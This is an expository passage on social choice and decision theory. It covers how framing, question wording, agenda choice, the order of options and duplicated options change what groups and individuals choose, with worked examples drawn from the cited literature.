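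Splitting an attribute can change which option wins. Suppose plan A scores 0.9 on cost and 0.3 on environment, and plan B scores 0.4 and 0.7. With equal weights, A wins by 0.60 to 0.55. Now suppose we replace environment with pollution and scenery, and each plan's environment score applies to both. If people give each of the three attributes a third of the weight, environment counts for two thirds and B wins by 0.60 to 0.50. Real respondents divide weight less mechanically. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* models them as starting with equal weights within each group of attributes, then adjusting too little towards what they really think.

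The bias seen in group averages may not appear in every individual. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998) point out in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* that the early studies drew conclusions about individuals from averages over large groups, and that averaged weights tend towards equality anyway. If one person gives two attributes weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and another gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the average is 0.5 each, which describes neither person. *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* (2001) examined individuals and found that dividing an attribute sometimes raised its weight and sometimes lowered it.

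In *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, Pöyhönen (1998) proposes that the numbers people give often express only an order of importance, which the method then treats as exact proportions. This could produce both results. Suppose someone ranks environment first among three attributes and gives them 3, 2 and 1 points, so environment gets half the weight. If environment is then split into pollution and scenery, the four attributes get 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. Environment gets 70% of the weight if its two parts rank first and second, but 30% if each part looks minor on its own and they rank third and fourth. The form of the questions also matters when the list of attributes stays fixed. In *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026) had 336 participants weigh three attributes of an apartment, and the weights changed significantly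 depending on which attribute the trade-off questions were built on.

Judgments of probability show a similar pattern, which Craig Fox and his co-authors call *partition dependence*. In *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* (2003), Fox and Rottenstreich asked some people how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the coming week. This wording suggests two cases, Sunday or not, and a starting point of one half. They asked others how likely it was that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven cases and a starting point of one seventh. Each group's answers leaned towards its starting point. The list of hazards on a form could sway a panel's estimates of a technology's risks in the same way, even if nobody misstates a fact.

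### One option at a time, or side by side

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked students what they would pay for two second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and was like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered about $19 for the intact dictionary and $27 for the torn one. Students who saw only one offered more for the intact dictionary (about $24) than for the torn one (about $20). Hsee's explanation is that few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they see another dictionary, whereas anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad.

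In a related experiment from 1998, Hsee asked people to judge the generosity of a friend who gave either a $45 scarf, from a shop where scarves cost up to $50, or a $55 coat, from a shop where coats cost up to $500. Among people who saw only one gift, those shown the scarf rated the friend as more generous. The Many Labs 2 project repeated this with more than 7,000 participants and found an effect size of about 0.8, slightly larger than the original.

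Neither judging options separately nor comparing them is always the better guide to people's true judgements. Comparison helps with the dictionaries because it lets people make sense of the number of entries. But it can also draw attention to a difference that would never matter to someone living with one of the options. For aggregation, this implies only that the scores people give to single options and the choices they make between pairs are answers to different questions and need not agree. The same is true of AI raters who score one answer at a time and those who compare two.

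### Choice from a menu and a frame

Salant and Rubinstein (2008) give a general notation for such results in *(A, f): Choice with Frames*. Standard theory describes a person's choices with a function that picks one option from every menu *A*. Salant and Rubinstein replace this with a function *c*(*A*, *f*), where *f* is a frame, an observable factor that affects the choice but would be irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options. Ordinary rational choice is the special case in which changing *f* never changes *c*(*A*, *f*).

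If we ignore the frame and record everything a person picks from *A* under at least one frame, we get a set of choices instead of a single one. Salant and Rubinstein work out conditions under which these sets look like the choices of somebody with a consistent but possibly incomplete ranking. Suppose a person ranks three options *x*, *y*, *z* in one frame and *y*, *x*, *z* in the other. We can conclude that *x* and *y* are both better than *z*, but we can't rank *x* against *y* unless we have some outside reason to trust one frame more.

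Suppose two groups are drawn from the same population, and each sees the same option in a different frame. Let *p* be the share who choose it in the first frame and *q* the share who choose it in the second. If a share *s* of the population would choose it in both frames, then a share 1 − *p* − *q* + *s* would reject it in both. The first of these shares minus the second is *p* + *q* − 1, whatever *s* is.

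For surgery, *p* is 0.82 and *q* is 0.56, so people who would always choose surgery outnumber those who would always choose radiation by 38 percentage points. For the sure programme in the disease problem, *p* is 0.72 and *q* is 0.22, so people who would always gamble outnumber those who would always choose the sure programme by 6 points. That lead is about one standard error and could easily be chance. The surgery experiment therefore gives some evidence of a collective preference independent of framing, while the disease experiment gives almost none.

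We know less about individuals. The share who would switch between treatments is at least 26%, the gap between the frames, but it could be as high as 62% if some people switch in the unexpected direction. We can't infer the preferences of those who switch. Leaving them out of the count means deciding that they have no say, which is hard to defend if they would settle on an answer after a little thought.

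### When the description is what people choose

In Salant and Rubinstein's model, the analyst knows that two frames present the same options, but the person choosing may not. *Constructive Decision Theory* (Blume, Easley and Halpern, 2018) builds a theory around this possibility by defining preferences over descriptions of options. Standard decision theory starts from a list of possible states of the world and treats an option as a function that assigns an outcome to each state. Blume and colleagues observe that real choices come as descriptions, such as "buy 100 shares of IBM", without a list of states.

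In this model, the objects of choice are therefore *syntactic*, meaning strings of symbols. A person chooses among small programs of the form "if *t* then *a*, else *b*", where *a* and *b* are actions and *t* is a *test*, a statement about the world. Basic tests can be combined with "and" and "not". In the lung cancer problem, let *L* be "90 of 100 live through the post-operative period" and *D* be "10 of 100 die". These are separate basic tests, and the rules for "and" and "not" don't connect them, so four combinations are possible: both true, both false, only *L* true, and only *D* true.

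Blume and colleagues prove that if someone's preferences among programs satisfy certain axioms, then there is a set of states, a set of outcomes, a probability distribution and a utility function such that the person acts to maximise expected utility. The theorem constructs the states from the person's preferences, so they may include ones in which *L* is true and *D* is false. Somebody who has not connected the two statements can therefore choose surgery after reading *L* and radiation after reading *D* and still satisfy every axiom.

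The connections a person does make between tests form a *theory*, a set of tests that the person takes to be true in every state. If the theory includes "*L* if and only if *D*", only two of the four combinations of truth values for *L* and *D* remain. "Surgery if *L*" and "surgery if *D*" then stand for the same function from states to outcomes, so a person whose preferences satisfy the axioms must treat them alike.

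This makes recovering a single preference partly a matter of explanation. We can ask people whether they accept that the two sets of figures are equivalent, then ask them to choose again. If they now give the same answer under both frames, that answer is plausibly their true judgement. If they accept the equivalence but still answer differently, the theory can't represent them as maximising expected utility, and there may be no single preference to find. People who don't accept the equivalence are harder to deal with, because they have preferences only about descriptions. An aggregator who merges their two answers is relying on its own theory of the world rather than theirs.

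Tversky and Kahneman set a stricter standard. Their principle of *invariance* requires a person to make the same choice under any two descriptions they would consider equivalent on reflection, even if they have not yet reflected. By this standard, someone who chooses differently because they haven't connected the two descriptions has made an understandable mistake. People effortlessly turn sentences into a common form, and mostly don't notice whether a sentence was active or passive, but they don't turn options into a common form in the same way.

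### When a change of wording is a reason

Two replies hold that some framing effects are not mistakes. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that a listener can learn different things from two logically equivalent statements, because speakers don't choose their words at random. In one experiment, people poured half the water from a full cup into an empty one. Both cups were then half empty, but when asked for the "half-empty" cup, people tended to pick the one that had been full. The phrase conveyed information about the cup's earlier state.

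A doctor's wording can likewise hint at which treatments the doctor favours. Suppose doctors quote survival rates 80% of the time for treatments they favour and 40% of the time for treatments they don't, and that they favour half of all treatments. A patient who hears a survival rate should infer a two-thirds chance that the doctor favours the treatment. It is reasonable for the patient to take this into account as long as the doctor chose the words freely and knows something relevant.

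When an experiment assigns frames at random, the hint carries no information. Participants may not realise this, so the reply can clear them of irrationality without making their answers a better guide to what they want. In a referendum, the hint is about whoever drafted the text, who may oppose the measure. Even an honest hint is a single piece of evidence shared by all voters, and like the evidence before Dietrich and List's jurors, it doesn't become more reliable when a million people act on it.

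In a related objection, Mandel (2014) argues in *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?* that many readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. On that reading, the two texts are not equivalent, so it makes sense to prefer the first programme only when it is described in terms of lives saved. Researchers disagree about how much of the effect this explains.

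Neither point explains another of Tversky and Kahneman's results. They asked 150 people to make two choices together. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and the second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people, 73%, chose the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Just 3% chose the opposite combination, which has the same odds but leaves people $10 better off in either case. When 86 others saw the combined gambles written out, all of them chose the better one. No hint in the wording could make it sensible to choose a gamble that leaves you $10 worse off whatever happens. Tversky and Kahneman add that people are very surprised when they learn what they have chosen.

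The other reply, from John Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991), is that we should treat two outcomes as different if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. An apparent inconsistency may then disappear, because the person was choosing between different things.

*From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022) reviews experiments with economic games in which the money at stake does not explain what people do. In one, John List gave some participants $10 and a partner $5, and let them pass on up to $5 to the partner. About 70% gave something. When List also let them take $1 from the partner, the most common choice was to give nothing, although only 20% took the dollar. Keeping $10 is the same monetary outcome in both versions, but it shows restraint only when the participant could have taken more. A person can reasonably care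 about that difference, so Broome's reply seems to succeed here.

Whether the difference is justified is less clear when only a label changes. Responders in a bargaining game turn down an offer more often if the option is called "rejecting the proposer's offer" than if it is called "reducing the proposer's payoff". Both labels are accurate, and people might endorse the difference on reflection or be embarrassed by it. Players also cooperate at different rates in a prisoner's dilemma depending on whether it is called "the community game" or "the Wall Street game". That difference is easier to defend as information leakage, because players get an idea from the name of what their partner will do. Some supposed effects are themselves doubtful. Capraro and colleagues cite four experiments that failed to reproduce the finding that people are more generous when they take from a partner's money instead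 of giving from their own.

Without Broome's condition, the reply would imply that nobody could ever be inconsistent, because any difference in description would make a different outcome. The 400 deaths in the disease problem are the same under either wording, and it is hard to think of a reason to prefer them under one. But deciding which differences give reasons to prefer one outcome is an ethical judgement, and someone has to make it before the votes can be added up.

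### The order of options as a tool for the organiser

A description of several options also puts them in an order, and whoever runs a vote usually chooses that order. In *Anchor-proofness in Voting*, Fioravanti and Terzopoulou (2026) study what the organizer can achieve by choosing the order under approval voting, where each voter approves any number of alternatives and the alternative with the most approvals wins.

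In Fioravanti and Terzopoulou's model, each voter has a fixed ranking and a fixed set of acceptable alternatives. Voters see the alternatives one at a time, in an order that a planner may set separately for each voter. They approve an alternative if it is acceptable and better than every acceptable one they have already seen, and they can't go back. The best alternative so far acts as an *anchor* that makes later ones look worse. Fioravanti and Terzopoulou motivate this with evidence from other settings, including a study of interviews in which assessors rated a candidate lower when the other candidates they saw were stronger.

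Suppose five voters find both *a* and *b* acceptable. Two prefer *a* and three prefer *b*. If each voter sees their favourite first, they approve only that one, and *b* wins by 3 to 2. If everyone sees *a* first, the two who prefer *a* approve only *a*, while the other three approve *a* and then *b*, so *a* wins by 5 to 3.

Fioravanti and Terzopoulou call a rule *anchor-proof* if changing the order never changes its result. They prove that the only anchor-proof rules based on approval ballots are constant ones, which give the same result however people vote.

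1. If a rule is not constant, there must be some situation in which one voter can change the result by submitting one ballot instead of another.
2. We can always find two such ballots that share at least one alternative. If the original two do not overlap, their union overlaps with both, and it must give a different result from at least one of them.
3. Imagine that the voter likes the shared alternative best and finds everything acceptable. To get either ballot, the planner shows its members from worst to best, then everything else. The voter approves each member in turn and rejects the rest, because the favourite has already appeared.

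One biased voter is therefore enough for reordering to change the result, if that voter can be decisive. But the theorem only establishes that some profile is vulnerable, and many are not. When a single alternative leads on first places, approval voting is safe from reordering exactly when more voters rank the leader first than find any single rival acceptable. Reordering can't influence voters who accept only their favourite. If everybody finds two or more alternatives acceptable, the planner can always change the approval result. Reordering thus has more effect in a tolerant electorate, where voters accept many options, than in a polarised one.

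The planner's power also depends on what the planner knows about the voters. Fioravanti and Terzopoulou count a rule as manipulable only if the planner has an order that does at least as well as every other order in all the profiles the planner considers possible, and strictly better than some order in at least one. With no information about voters, no such order exists for approval voting. Knowing how many voters accept each alternative can be enough to make the rule manipulable. If all *n* voters accept *a* and only *n* − 1 accept each rival, a planner who shows *a* first to everyone guarantees that it wins alone. Knowing only how many voters rank each alternative first can also be enough, though the example used to show this is harmless because the planner only secures a win for an alternative that everyone likes best.

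The result for planners without information is less reassuring than it sounds, because it rules out only an order that is best in every case. A planner who wants *a* to win can still take any order and move *a* to the front. In this model, *a* then keeps all its approvals and may gain more, while no rival can gain any, since *a* is now an anchor that every rival must beat. This requires no knowledge of the voters, and every voter still sees every option, accurately described.

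## Why does dividing a decision into separate questions change the result?

An organiser who can't change the options or their order may still be able to choose the questions. *Decision framing in judgment aggregation* (Cariani, Pauly and Snyder, 2008) gives a small example based on the German parliament's 1991 debate about moving from Bonn to Berlin. A committee of three must decide whether parliament should move to Berlin (*p*) and whether the government should (*q*). Parliament also considered a motion that the two should not be separated (*r*). If each institution must be in either Bonn or Berlin, *r* means that *p* and *q* have the same answer.

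| Member | *p*: parliament moves | *q*: government moves | *r*: same city |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | no | no |
| 3 | no | yes | no |

Under *issue-wise majority*, a committee decides each question separately by majority vote and combines the answers. If it votes on *p* and *q*, both pass by 2 to 1, so both institutions move. If it votes on *p* and *r*, the majority accepts *p* and rejects *r*, so parliament moves and the government stays in Bonn. If it votes on *q* and *r*, the government moves and parliament stays.

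The answers to any two of the questions determine the answer to the third, so each pair fully describes the same four alternatives. The members' opinions don't change, but each pair of questions leads to a different member's first choice.

### The discursive dilemma

If the committee votes on all three questions, the majority accepts *p*, accepts *q* and denies that *p* and *q* have the same answer. Each member's answers are consistent, but the majority's answers contradict each other. This is called the *discursive dilemma*, or the doctrinal paradox.

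In the usual version, a conclusion depends on several premises. Suppose the committee only needs to know whether both institutions should move. Under a *conclusion-based* procedure, the members vote on this directly, and two of the three vote no. Under a *premise-based* procedure, they vote on *p* and *q* separately, and because a majority accepts each, the answer is yes. But if the premises are *p* and *r*, the premise-based procedure also gives no, so whether a dilemma arises depends on how the committee divides the question.

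A group could try to avoid the problem by agreeing on a procedure. Bonnefon (2009), in *Behavioral evidence for framing effects in the resolution of the doctrinal paradox*, tested whether people have a stable preference for one. He showed 260 people seven experts' verdicts on an employee. Four experts thought the employee competent and four thought him motivated, but only two thought him both. Participants read an argument for counting the two qualities separately, which makes him "competent and motivated", and an argument for counting only the experts who credited him with both, which does not. The verdict from the separate counts won 61% support. When the same people later saw the table with "incompetent" and "unmotivated" in place of the original words, 45% supported the verdict from the separate counts, which now went against the employee.

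In a second experiment, 244 other people judged whether an employee was "competent or motivated". Three experts said he was competent, three said he was motivated, and five said he was at least one of the two. The share of participants who followed the combined count was 57% when it favoured the employee, and 44% when the words were negative and the count went against him.

The positive version always came first, so the order may have affected the results. Replacing "competent" with "incompetent" also changes what the experts believe, so the two versions describe different cases. Comparing the two experiments gives a better test of wording. If "not incompetent" means "competent", the negative table in the second experiment contains the same opinions as the positive table in the first. With one of these tables, 61% of participants judged the employee favourably, and with the other 56% did,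 a gap small enough to be due to chance. For the other matching pair, the figures were 55% and 57%.

Logically equivalent descriptions thus produced almost the same verdicts. In all four conditions a small majority gave the employee the benefit of the doubt, and people seem to have favoured whichever procedure led to that result. Bonnefon similarly suggests that people choose the procedure least likely to produce the mistake they are worried about. If that is right, a group that already knows its members' opinions may in effect be arguing about the result when it argues about the procedure.

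### A rule that ignores the choice of questions

Cariani and colleagues look for rules that give the same result whichever questions the group uses. A *position* is a complete and consistent set of answers, so *k* independent yes-or-no questions allow 2ᵏ positions. A *translation* τ describes the same positions with different questions and is mathematically a permutation of the positions. For example, somebody who wants only the government to move answers (no, yes) to *p* and *q*, but (no, no) to *p* and *r*, because they want the institutions apart.

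A rule *F* is *translation invariant* if, for every profile of positions and every translation,

*F*(τ(*v*₁), …, τ(*v*ₙ)) = τ(*F*(*v*₁, …, *v*ₙ)).

Translating the ballots and then counting them must give the same result as counting them and then translating the outcome. Issue-wise majority fails this test in the Bonn example. Counting first gives (yes, yes), which translation leaves unchanged. Translating first gives the ballots (yes, yes), (yes, no) and (no, no), and counting those gives (yes, no).

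The idea comes from the philosophy of science. Some philosophers proposed measuring how far a false theory is from the truth by counting the basic statements it gets wrong. David Miller objected in 1974 that the count changes if we pick different statements as basic. Cariani and colleagues argue that the same dependence is a fault in a voting rule. A group whose rule depends on the questions must first choose them, which gives whoever makes the choice a chance to steer the result. The group may have neither the authority to choose nor good criteria for choosing. In the Bonn case, the three pairs of questions seem equally good.

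One reply is that some questions are more basic than others. This is true of some decisions, but Cariani and colleagues seem right that there is no reason to expect it of every decision. They also report an objection from the economist Klaus Nehring. An invariant rule must accept anything that all the voters accept, but unanimity can mislead when people agree for different reasons.

Suppose three engineers inspect a machine with three parts. Each part is as likely to be faulty as sound, and each engineer judges each part correctly 90% of the time, independently. Each engineer finds one fault, in a different part, so all three conclude that the machine is faulty. But for each part, two of the three engineers judge it sound, which makes it 90% likely to be sound. The chance that all three parts are sound is 0.9³, or about 73%. The engineers should therefore decide part by part, even though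 this means rejecting a conclusion they all hold.

Cariani and colleagues reply that such cases assume we know which questions are independent, while invariance is meant for groups that don't know this. Their reply fits the distinction between the two targets of aggregation. When there is a correct answer and separate evidence for each part of it, we can use that evidence to decide how to divide the question. The Bonn committee has no comparable basis for choosing between "government in Berlin" and "same city" as the second question.

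### What invariance costs

Few rules are translation invariant. Cariani and colleagues prove that, with *n* voters and at least *n* + 2 positions, an invariant rule must always return the position of one of the voters.

1. Suppose the rule returns a position *w* that no voter holds. The voters hold at most *n* positions, so there must be another position, *x*, that no voter holds either.
2. Take the translation that swaps *w* and *x* and leaves every other position alone. It changes nobody's ballot, so the rule must still return *w*.
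3. Invariance requires the rule to return the translation of *w*, which is *x*. This is a contradiction.

The Bonn committee has three members and four positions, one position fewer than this condition requires, which makes a strange rule possible. The rule returns the position with no supporters if there is exactly one, and otherwise returns member 1's position. It is translation invariant, but it would keep both institutions in Bonn, which no member wanted.

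When there are enough positions, an invariant rule can depend only on which voters agree with each other. It groups voters who hold identical positions, and the pattern of groups determines which group wins. Cariani and colleagues call such rules *sectarian*. The most natural one picks the most common position and breaks ties in favour of the lowest-numbered voter.

Sectarian rules can't treat all voters alike. If everybody holds a different position, swapping positions among the voters doesn't change the pattern of groups, so the same person must win every time. Sectarian rules are also open to insincere voting unless they are outright dictatorships. Under the tie-breaking rule just described, member 1 wins in the Bonn example and both institutions move. Member 2, who doesn't want both to move, could pretend to agree with member 3, and then only the government would move. An invariant rule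 therefore avoids fights over which questions to ask, but can give people a reason to misreport their views.

A sectarian rule also ignores how similar positions are. Suppose ten people answer eight yes-or-no questions. Two of them answer no to everything, and each of the other eight answers yes to all but one question, a different one for each person. Yes then wins every question 7 to 3, but the most common position is no to everything, with two supporters to at most one for any other position. No invariant rule can take into account that the other eight people nearly agree. Cariani and colleagues prove that every translation preserves a measure of distance between positions only if the measure makes all different positions equally far apart.

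This rules out a popular family of methods. *Agenda Separability in Judgment Aggregation* (Lang, Slavkovik and Vesic, 2016) examines several rules, including the *median rule*, which picks the position with the fewest total disagreements with the ballots across all voters and questions. For the Bonn committee, it gives the same results as issue-wise majority when there are two questions. With all three questions, it returns a three-way tie between the members' positions. Asking the redundant question removes the advantage that one member gets from each pair of questions, but somebody still has to decide which questions to include.

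Lang and colleagues propose a more modest requirement, *agenda separability*. If any answers to one group of questions are logically compatible with any answers to another, a separable rule can decide the two groups independently and combine the results. The median rule meets this requirement. But they note that *x* and "*x* if and only if *y*" are independent in this sense, just as *x* and *y* are. The Bonn committee therefore has no reason, based on logical independence, to prefer one pair of questions to another.

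The impossibility proof relies on translations that nobody would propose, such as one that swaps two positions no voter holds. With three yes-or-no questions there are 8! = 40,320 translations, and a real dispute is likely to involve only a handful. A rule that gave the same result under those few would address most of the practical concern. Cariani and colleagues similarly suggest keeping part of the language fixed and requiring invariance only within a set of related questions.

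### Leaving some questions open

Cariani and colleagues attribute the unequal treatment of voters to tie-breaking, which the rule must do because the group always has to reach one complete position. A rule that may return several positions can instead return all those tied for the most support. This version of plurality is translation invariant and treats all voters alike. In the Bonn example, it returns the positions of all three members, so the committee has decided only that at least one institution should move, which is all that the three positions have in common.

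Such a rule avoids unequal treatment by sometimes deciding very little. Seven yes-or-no questions allow 128 positions, so twenty people could easily hold twenty different ones, and the rule would return all twenty. The rule still does not account for near-agreement, because a version of the earlier theorem also applies to it under a mild extra condition. A group that has to act may also be unable to leave a question open.

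### When all voters get the result they like least

Each result in the Bonn example was at least one member's first choice. With three questions, issue-wise majority can do much worse. The *Handbook of Computational Social Choice* (Brandt, Conitzer and colleagues, 2016) reproduces an example by the political scientists Dean Lacy and Emerson Niou. We can read it as a vote on three building projects in a town that can afford only two. YYN means building the first two and not the third.

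| Voter | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | YYN | YNY | NYY | YYY |
| 2 | YNY | NYY | YYN | YYY |
| 3 | NYY | YYN | YNY | YYY |

The four other packages lie between third and last place. If all three voters vote for their favourites, each project passes by 2 to 1. The town then builds all three projects, a package that nobody voted for and every voter ranks last. Steven Brams, Marc Kilgour and William Zwicker named this kind of result the paradox of multiple elections, in which the winning combination can be the one with the fewest votes.

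No rule could identify YYY as a bad choice from these ballots, because the voters would have cast the same yes-or-no votes if they had all ranked YYY second, as a good compromise.

Different questions would also have changed the result. Suppose the ballot asks whether to build the first project, whether to build the second, and whether to build an even number of projects. The answers determine a package just as the original ones do. The first two questions pass by 2 to 1 and the third passes unanimously, so the town builds only the first two projects. The third question would be unusual on a ballot, but it lets the voters express a point they all agree on, which the original questions leave out.

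Issue-wise majority fails here because preferences are not *separable*. A voter's preferences are separable if their preferred answer to each question does not depend on the answers to the others. Voter 1 wants the first project if the town builds the second but not the third, and opposes it if the town builds both. If all voters have separable preferences, a package that everyone ranks last can't win. For example, if they all ranked YYY last, they would all prefer "no" on every question, so they would unanimously reject every project.

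Even when preferences are separable, voting on each question separately can produce a bad result. Suppose each of three projects is worth +1 to two of three districts and −3 to the third, with a different district losing each time. Preferences are separable because the payoffs add up. Each project passes by 2 to 1, and every district ends up with 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, so all three would have been better off rejecting everything. This happens because a yes-or-no vote doesn't show how much each project matters to a voter.

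Brandt and colleagues' handbook calls the assumption of separable preferences patently unrealistic in many contexts. In November 2012, Californians voted on eleven propositions, two of which would have raised taxes for education in different ways. A voter could reasonably have wanted one of these taxes but not both, and the ballot gave voters no way to express that.

### The power to group features

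Combining questions that affect one another into a single vote might help, but someone then has to decide which questions to combine. Marengo and Pasquali model this decision as a source of power in *The construction of choice*.

1. Each outcome is a list of features, such as 011, where 1 means yes and 0 means no.
2. An authority groups the features into *objects*, each containing one or more features. Every feature must belong to at least one object.
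3. Voters start from a status quo and take one object at a time. They consider every way of setting its features while the other features stay fixed, and adopt any change that a majority prefers.
4. They go through the objects repeatedly until no further change can win, which makes the outcome *stable*, or until they are going round in a cycle.

Marengo and Pasquali stress in *How to construct alternatives* that the power to group features into questions is different from the power to raise some issues and ignore others, because every grouping covers every feature.

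In the simplest example, five voters all rank 011 first. If the features form a single object, 011 wins from any starting point. If each feature is a separate object, voting can get stuck at 000, because moving to 010 or 001 loses by 3 to 2 and moving to 100 loses by 4 to 1. All five voters would like to change the last two features together, but they can vote on only one feature at a time. This result depends on comparing each change with the status quo. If the voters had named their preferred answer on each feature instead, they would have chosen 011 unanimously.

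Grouping can also remove a Condorcet cycle. In a concrete version of another of Marengo and Pasquali's examples, a town council must spend some money on a pool or a library, or refund it to taxpayers.

| Member | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | refund | pool | library |
| B | pool | library | refund |
| C | library | refund | pool |

A majority prefers the refund to the pool, the pool to the library and the library to the refund, so comparing all the options leads to a cycle. Now suppose the council votes separately on whether to build the pool and whether to build the library, with a refund if it builds neither. Everyone ranks building both last. Because the pool and the library differ on both questions, the council never compares them directly, which removes the cycle. Wherever it starts, the council ends up with the library, C's favourite.

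The result also depends on which features are used to describe the options. If the refund gets its own yes-or-no question, any two of the three options differ on two questions. Changing one answer never turns one of these options into another, so all three are stable as long as everyone ranks the remaining combinations lower. The council then keeps whichever of the three it starts with. The alternatives and the members' preferences are the same as before, but there are now three possible results instead of one.

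Marengo and Pasquali's example about the median voter is less convincing. Seven voters choose a policy level from 0 to 7, and each has a different favourite from 1 to 7. Level 4, the median voter's favourite, beats every other level in a direct vote. They then write the levels as binary numbers and let people vote on each digit. Voting can now stop at 011, or level 3, which differs from the median voter's 100 in every digit. They describe this as an outright loss for the median voter, but level 3 is one step away from level 4 and is the median voter's third choice out of eight. A real ballot is also unlikely to ask people to vote on the binary digits of a tax rate.

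### Fewer cycles, more possible results

The organiser cannot always make a chosen outcome stable by regrouping the features. Amendola, Marengo and Settepanella (2012) show in *Decidability and manipulability in social choice* that some grouping makes an outcome stable if and only if every outcome that beats it differs from it in at least two features. If an outcome that beats it is only one feature away, voters can find it under any grouping, because some object must contain that feature. If all the outcomes that beat it are further away, making each feature a separate object prevents voters from finding them.

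Stability alone may not be enough for an organiser who can't choose the status quo. Amendola and Settepanella therefore distinguish a stronger kind of outcome, which the organiser can reach from any starting point by choosing a suitable grouping.

To see how often grouping matters, Marengo and Pasquali simulated 1,000 populations of 99 voters. Each voter had a random ranking of the 256 possible combinations of eight yes-or-no features. The last column below follows from the averages they report.

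| Grouping of the eight features | Populations with a stable outcome | Average number of stable outcomes where any exist | Share of starting points that lead to a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object of eight | 47 | 1 | 95% |
| Two objects of four | 940 | 3.9 | 82% |
| Four objects of two | 1,000 | 9.2 | 50% |
| Eight single features | 1,000 | 15.7 | 5% |

Marengo and Pasquali describe a trade-off between *decidability* (reaching a result in reasonable time) and resistance to manipulation. Voting on fewer features at a time is quicker and makes cycles rarer. One round takes 16 comparisons if voters consider the two settings of each feature separately, and 256 if they consider all the packages. But with about sixteen stable outcomes, the result depends heavily on how the features are grouped, the order of the votes and the status quo, and an organiser may control all three.

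The size of the effect depends on assumptions about voters. Amendola and colleagues treat each majority comparison as an independent coin toss. With *n* yes-or-no features, a given outcome is stable under separate votes with probability 1/2ⁿ. There are 2ⁿ outcomes, so on average one is stable, however many features there are. The simulated voters have consistent rankings, so an outcome that beats one rival is more likely to beat the next, and about sixteen outcomes are stable. Neither model resembles a real electorate, where people's preferences tend to follow a few common patterns. The direction of the trade-off is more reliable than the numbers, because smaller objects always mean fewer comparisons and so fewer ways for an outcome to lose.

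### Voting in sequence or on whole packages

One possible remedy is to hold the votes one after another and announce each result before the next vote. Suppose the town with three projects does this, and each voter supports the answer that keeps their favourite remaining package possible. The first two projects each pass by 2 to 1. The third vote is then a choice between YYN and YYY, and all three voters reject the third project. The last vote is always between two complete packages, so a package that every voter ranks last can't win if voters rank the packages strictly and vote sincerely at that stage.

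The order of the votes still matters. If the town votes on project 2, then project 3, then project 1, the result is NYY. The order 3, 1, 2 gives YNY. In each case the first two projects voted on pass and the last one fails, so whoever sets the order decides which project the town gives up.

The result changes again when voters look ahead. In the original order, voter 2 can see that passing the first project will lead to YYN, their third choice, while rejecting it will lead to NYY, their second. If voter 2 therefore votes against the first project, it fails and the town builds the other two.

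Sequential voting also doesn't help the three districts with separable preferences. Each project benefits two of them whatever the town has already decided, so all three projects pass in any order, and every district ends up worse off.

Voting on whole packages lets people express what they think of combinations. In the project example, if voters name only their favourite package, YYN, YNY and NYY get one vote each and YYY gets none. If they rank all eight packages, YYN beats YNY, YNY beats NYY and NYY beats YYN, each by 2 to 1. This Condorcet cycle is fairly harmless because everybody prefers each of the three packages to building all three projects. Even drawing lots among them would give the town a better result than issue-wise majority.

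The districts' rankings of packages contain information that separate votes discard, but the result depends on the voting rule. Pairwise majority produces a cycle: one project beats none, two beat one, three beat two, and none beats three. The Borda count picks the best outcome, rejecting everything. If tied packages share their points equally, rejecting everything gets 12 points, each single project 11, each pair 10, and all three together 9.

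Ranking whole packages takes a lot of effort. California's eleven propositions allow 2,048 combinations, which hardly anybody could rank. One compromise is to combine only the questions that affect one another. Five of the eleven propositions were listed under budget and tax, so voters could have ranked 32 packages of those five and answered the other six separately. But 32 packages is still a long list, and a proposition outside the group might interact with one inside it. Whoever chose the group would also have the power that Marengo and Pasquali describe.

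## How do duplicated and merged options change the winner?

A town that votes on whole packages must also decide how many to list. Suppose 60 of 100 voters want a pool and 40 want a library. The pool wins a plurality vote. If the ballot lists an indoor and an outdoor pool and the pool's supporters divide evenly, each version gets 30 votes, and the library wins with 40. In *Elections and Strategic Voting*, Dasgupta and Maskin (2019) see the same effect in the 2016 Republican primaries. Donald Trump did not get a majority in any of his first 17 victories, because mainstream Republicans split the vote against him.

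Under the Borda count, adding a near-duplicate of an option can help that option win. Suppose 60 voters prefer *a* to *b* and 40 prefer *b* to *a*, so *a* wins by 60 points to 40. If the ballot also includes *b*′, a slightly worse version of *b* that every voter ranks just below *b*, then *b* beats *a* by 140 points to 120.

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | *a* | *b* | *b*′ |
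| 40 | *b* | *b*′ | *a* |

The score of *a* is now 60 × 2 = 120, and the score of *b* is 60 × 1 + 40 × 2 = 140, so *b* wins. The 40 voters who prefer *b* rank the duplicate between *b* and *a*, which doubles *b*'s lead on their ballots from one point to two. The other 60 voters rank the duplicate last, so *a*'s lead on their ballots stays at one point.

*Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) proves that if at least one voter prefers *b* to *a*, adding enough duplicates of *b* can overcome any Borda deficit. If 99 of 100 voters prefer *a*, *b* needs 99 copies that every voter ranks just below it, and then wins by 9,901 points to 9,900.

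Merging options can also mislead. Suppose 35 voters want an indoor pool, 25 want an outdoor pool and 40 want a library, and the supporters of each pool prefer the library to the other pool. The library would beat the indoor pool by 65 to 35 and the outdoor pool by 75 to 25. But if the ballot offers only "pool" or "library", and people vote for the heading that contains their favourite, "pool" wins by 60 to 40, even though most voters prefer the library to whichever pool the town then builds.

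### Independence of clones

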